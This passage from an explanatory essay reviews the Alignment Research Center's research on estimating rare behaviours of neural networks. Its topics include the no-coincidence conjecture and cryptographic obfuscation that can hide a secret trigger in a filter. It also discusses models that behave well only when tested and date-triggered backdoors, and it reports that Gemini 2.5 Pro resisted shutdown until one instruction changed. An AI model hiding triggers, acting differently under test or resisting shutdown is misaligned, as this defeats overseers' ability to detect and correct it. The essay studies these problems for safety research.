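One reply is that importance sampling already uses some understanding, since it requires knowing roughly which inputs cause the event. Plain sampling uses none, so it is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether an explanation contains any information. Someone choosing a method for practical use should compare the explanation with the best alternative, as the stronger versions of the principle require.

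Another new objection is that partial understanding can be useful long before it beats sampling. Suppose the filter blocks 0.6% of the mail, and the engineer's rule about links and invoices disagrees with the filter on one message in a thousand, always in the same direction. A word search over all the mail gives the share that fits the rule, which differs from the share the filter blocks by 0.1 percentage points. Running the filter on 10,000 random messages estimates the blocked share with a typical error of 0.08 percentage points, so sampling is more accurate than the rule.

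But the head of IT can combine the two. She runs the filter on the same 10,000 messages, measures only how often it disagrees with the rule, and corrects the result of the word search accordingly. Her typical error is now about 0.03 percentage points. To get that accuracy by sampling alone, she would need about six times as many messages. (Statisticians call this method control variates.)

ARC could accept all this and still want more, because the combined method relies on sampling and so can't measure a kind of disagreement too rare to appear in 10,000 messages. For ordinary quantities, though, a pass-or-fail comparison with sampling gives the engineer's rule no credit, even though the rule is worth about 50,000 runs of the filter.

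### Does every deviation have a reason?

ARC's circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for about 49% of inputs. If its outputs were independent fair coin tosses, the share of 1s would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one half. ARC's principle requires every deviation too large to be chance to have a reason short enough to serve as advice.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to find an argument that explained it, even if the argument fell short of a proof. In a real case, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing heuristic reason for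 this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Eric Neyman stated a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which no two inputs lead to the same output. For a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

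- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The property is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves randomly, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none is

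(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Yet some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. One that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

V can accept a circuit that might not have property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ combinations of those remaining bits end in n zeros, so the chance that none produces an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the 37% of such circuits that have property P and, unless someone finds more structure, it will also accept the 63% that don't. This is allowed because circuits that leave a third of their bits unchanged are very rare among random circuits.

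If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP ≠ coNP. The weaker task is much easier, because V only has to detect some structure that sets a circuit apart from random ones.

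The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reported that small circuits with the property have very obvious structure that explains it, but nobody knows whether this holds for larger circuits. ARC also acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The paper's forum version calls belief in the conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's agenda. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture were false.

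Refuting it would also be difficult. A reader pointed out that presenting a family of circuits with a proof that they have the property would not refute it, because the proof could serve as the advice. ARC replied that someone could still show that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson extended the conjecture to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They needed random networks that behave like random functions. Using a physics-style approximation, they found that very wide networks do this exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't, because its average is 0.399. The width may have to grow exponentially to make the outputs as independent as the argument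 requires. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are "agnostic" about whether the conjecture is true.

### Truths that might have no reason

One commenter on ARC's post called the general principle almost certainly false, because in any formal system some short true statements have astronomically long proofs. The commenter thought heuristic arguments wouldn't help, because any system of them must have similar gaps. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary, and no explanation of them is shorter than checking them.

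Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover arbitrary truths. There are 1,024 statements that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about 10 will be true, and we shouldn't look for reasons why. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one like it among all statements of the same length. Property P is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. The commenter still expected the principle to fail for the same reason that it fails for proofs, and the discussion didn't settle the matter.

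The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true. Matolcsi calls this "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda".

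Another objection is that the no-coincidence conjecture is weaker than what ARC needs. The conjecture allows advice of any polynomial length, but for a network with a trillion parameters, advice as long as the square of that number would be useless in practice. The matching sampling principle requires advice about as long as the parameters and an estimator as fast as sampling. ARC thinks advice only slightly longer than the circuit is probably enough, but the conjecture doesn't include that limit, so proving the conjecture would leave the matching sampling principle open.

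### Programs scrambled on purpose

Even if every deviation has a reason, someone may be able to hide that reason by scrambling the program. Winer takes this threat from cryptography, where the technique is called indistinguishability obfuscation. Its exact definition is somewhat weaker than his description, requiring only that if two programs have the same size and always behave alike, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

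This is already enough to hide a trigger in a mail filter. The standard construction uses a function G that turns a 128-bit key into a 256-bit code that looks random. Consider three filters of the same size:

- Filter A delivers every message.
- Filter B blocks a message only if it contains a key that G turns into the code y, where y is a random 256-bit string. G can produce only 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so almost certainly no key gives y, and B also delivers every message.
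- Filter C works like B, but its author chose a secret key and set y to the code for that key. C blocks any message that contains the key.

A and B behave alike, so nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Nobody can efficiently tell B from C either, because y looks random in both. Therefore, nobody who studies the scrambled code can efficiently tell whether the filter always delivers or has a secret trigger.

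ARC's reply to this threat is that the construction doesn't refute the claim that reasons exist. C blocks certain messages because of its key, which is only 128 bits long, and B blocks none because random codes almost never have a key. Someone who had watched the author write and scramble the filter could write down either reason.

Winer also sees a connection between watching a network's training and finding a short program that would produce the network, though he says ARC doesn't fully understand it. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the network completely, so in principle a short program describes all its structure. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster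 than the one before.

The reply works only if someone watches the training from the beginning. A company that adapts a downloaded model has no record of how it was trained. Matolcsi raises a similar problem for the original developers, who may continue training a base model made years earlier. He thinks ARC's position is that this could be fatal to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

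### What it costs to find the advice

In an early plan, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. ARC had some intuition for why the other steps should be possible, but no simple account of why this one should be.

The argument since then has been that training adds structure to a network gradually, so an algorithm that follows training can build up the explanation gradually too. A new objection is that explaining is a different task from training, because a training step only has to lower the loss and doesn't require a reason why the change helps. By analogy, a complete record of every mutation in the ancestry of birds would not by itself explain how wings produce lift. ARC might reply that the advice could describe how certain changes survived because they helped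 the animal fly, without including a theory of flight, much as ARC accepts advice that describes how training selected a network. It is unclear whether such advice would be enough to estimate anything else accurately.

Matolcsi examined the problem in more detail for ARC's plan at the time, which was to have an algorithm search within a limited budget for the explanation that scored best on some measure of quality. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewarded such improvements might use up its budget working out Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned, and never reach the parts of the model that could hide deception.

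Someone from ARC answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, training determines which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from something more general, without anyone specifying this. A search for explanations could make the same choices in parallel. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because training keeps whatever improves performance, but the explanation also has to cover scheming, even where that makes no difference to performance, without covering everything else that makes no difference.

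ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs to divide up the effort in this way. It now imagines one explanation for the whole network, with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. The explanation leaves out details that have no structure. The estimator works those out, as far as its budget allows, when a question depends on them. If the question takes many bits to specify, answering it may require about as many extra bits of advice. This approach removes the need to decide in advance which questions matter, but the same commenter acknowledged that it makes the agenda look "a lot more ambitious".

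ARC has partly worked out one case where the advice comes from watching training. The network has a single, very wide hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into one output. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the method drops the high-order cumulants and trained weights can make those the largest. ARC instead approximates the output by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. With 10 inputs, the degree-3 coefficients fill a table of 10³ = 1,000 numbers.

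These coefficients suit ARC's purpose because they are easy to update during training. The output, before its final activation function, is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so each coefficient is the same weighted sum of the neurons' coefficients and changes in a simple way when a weight changes. If the hidden layer is wide enough, all the necessary tables fit into the advice. Getting an estimate from them requires summing an infinite series of products of the tables, and in 2025 ARC could do this fast enough only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

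Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and giving it to an estimator. He expects good toy examples to be very valuable and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works at about 0%, and says that people at ARC usually give it 10–20%. He says a method that could explain several networks on different algorithmic tasks would change his mind and leave him "extremely impressed and surprised", while success on the second-largest-number task alone would count for much less. The AlgZoo networks make this test practical because they cover four tasks.

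### Explanations that nobody can read

*Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of ARC's agenda, says the methods should be "human-legible". ARC says the opposite, and expects neural networks' structure to be far too complex for people to understand fully. It doesn't think it safe to assume that the safety-relevant parts will be exceptions. Hilton doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for this work.

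There is a good argument for not requiring explanations to be readable. People found patterns in random directions of BERT and accepted saliency maps that barely depended on the model, so their feeling that they understand is a poor guide to whether they do. An estimator avoids this problem because nobody has to find its output convincing. A readability requirement would also exclude anything in a network that is too complicated for people to follow.

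Requiring explanations to match sampling would still overlook some of their benefits. People who read explanations sometimes notice things they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues discovered a flaw in their data because a feature responded to question marks. An estimator would have measured how often a classifier made mistakes on a stated distribution, but nobody would have thought to ask about question marks. A defendant who wants to know why a model predicted that he would reoffend also learns nothing from a trillion-parameter string.

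It is also hard to know when to trust the estimates. The head of IT could compare them with sampling on common events, and agreement would give her some reason to trust the estimates for rare ones. But she would not detect a mistake such as overlooking a slight overlap between the three conditions for a catastrophe by reading the advice or taking a sample of practical size.

A partial answer is that people would understand the estimator, even if they couldn't read its input. Mathematicians already trust computer-checked proofs that are too long for anyone to read, because they trust the program that checks them. But a proof checker rejects false steps, while ARC's estimator may use its advice without checking it. The estimator's guarantee would come from a theorem about the average error over many training runs, so the error could still be large for the head of IT's one filter.

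An explanation might also be useful without anyone reading it, if other programs can use it. In the small distillation experiment by Wu and colleagues, the estimate could be used directly to adjust the weights, so nobody had to look for the cause of an error to reduce it. ARC has also long hoped to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but came about for an unusual reason. According to Winer, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and it is mostly on hold.

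### Where the inputs come from

Wu and colleagues limit their hopes to cases where the inputs and the loss can be formally specified, such as board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Matolcsi thinks the biggest obstacle arises because language models learn from text that people wrote.

When the language model GPT-2 reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". Those words go together because of American history, which the network doesn't contain, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the text. But if that is allowed, an explanation could also treat it as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, and would then be useless for safety. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could allow the first brute fact and rule out the second.

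One of ARC's researchers conceded in reply that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem. A second network can make the inputs formal by generating them from random numbers, but someone has to train that network on real text, so it will contain the same brute facts.

ARC answered in 2026 that it doesn't need a line between facts an explanation can take as given and facts it can't, only a preference for simple facts. It would learn facts about the data, take them as given and deduce the model's behaviour from them. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model behaves well when tested", treated as a fact about the data, is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would exclude it. ARC would treat tools the same way, so if a model uses a calculator, the explanation can include the fact that calculators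 give correct results.

This sounds plausible, but nobody has tried it. ARC intends to do so once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Winer adds that an estimator needs at least some prior assumptions about the input distribution to learn it from examples.

Winer considers it safe to learn about inputs from samples because nothing has optimised the inputs to fool us. A new objection is that people who write jailbreaks do optimise inputs, and they change their methods when old ones stop working, so an estimate based on a sample of last month's messages could seriously understate next month's risk. ARC's plan includes a search for distributions on which the model fails, which would help to the extent that it finds the kinds of inputs attackers come up with.

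### When the average is the wrong number

Another new objection is that a single average can hide important differences. Suppose a fifth of the company's mail now comes in Portuguese, and requests for payment are equally common in both languages. If the filter responds to such requests in any language, it blocks 0.6% of all mail. If it depends on the English word "invoice", it blocks 0.48%. The two averages are close, but in the first case the filter blocks every Portuguese request for payment, and in the second it blocks none.

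Averages over time have the same weakness. If a date triggers a model's misbehaviour, every copy of the model misbehaves on the same day. If that happens on only one day in ten years, the average rate is about 0.03%, which could look tolerable.

One can respond by asking for a separate average for each office or each day. An estimator with a good explanation has an advantage here, because we can give it a new distribution without first collecting messages from it. But someone still has to suspect that the Portuguese mail matters and describe it.

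Debugging often doesn't require estimating an average. After reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, Google DeepMind's researchers changed one instruction and the model stopped resisting shutdown. They needed a correct guess about the cause and a way to test the change, which ARC's criterion doesn't measure. ARC can accept this, because researchers can check such a repair by running the model, and its criterion is intended for cases where running the model won't settle the question.

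A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* doubts that even a perfect estimator would deal with the hard part of alignment. ARC's target quantity relies on a detector that can mark single outputs as catastrophic. The commenter suspects that harm will usually come from a model's consistent behaviour over many outputs, none of which causes the harm by itself. In that case, a model could do great damage even though the probability that any one output is catastrophic is close to zero. One could define the target over long sequences of actions instead, but somebody would have to specify which sequences are bad. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.
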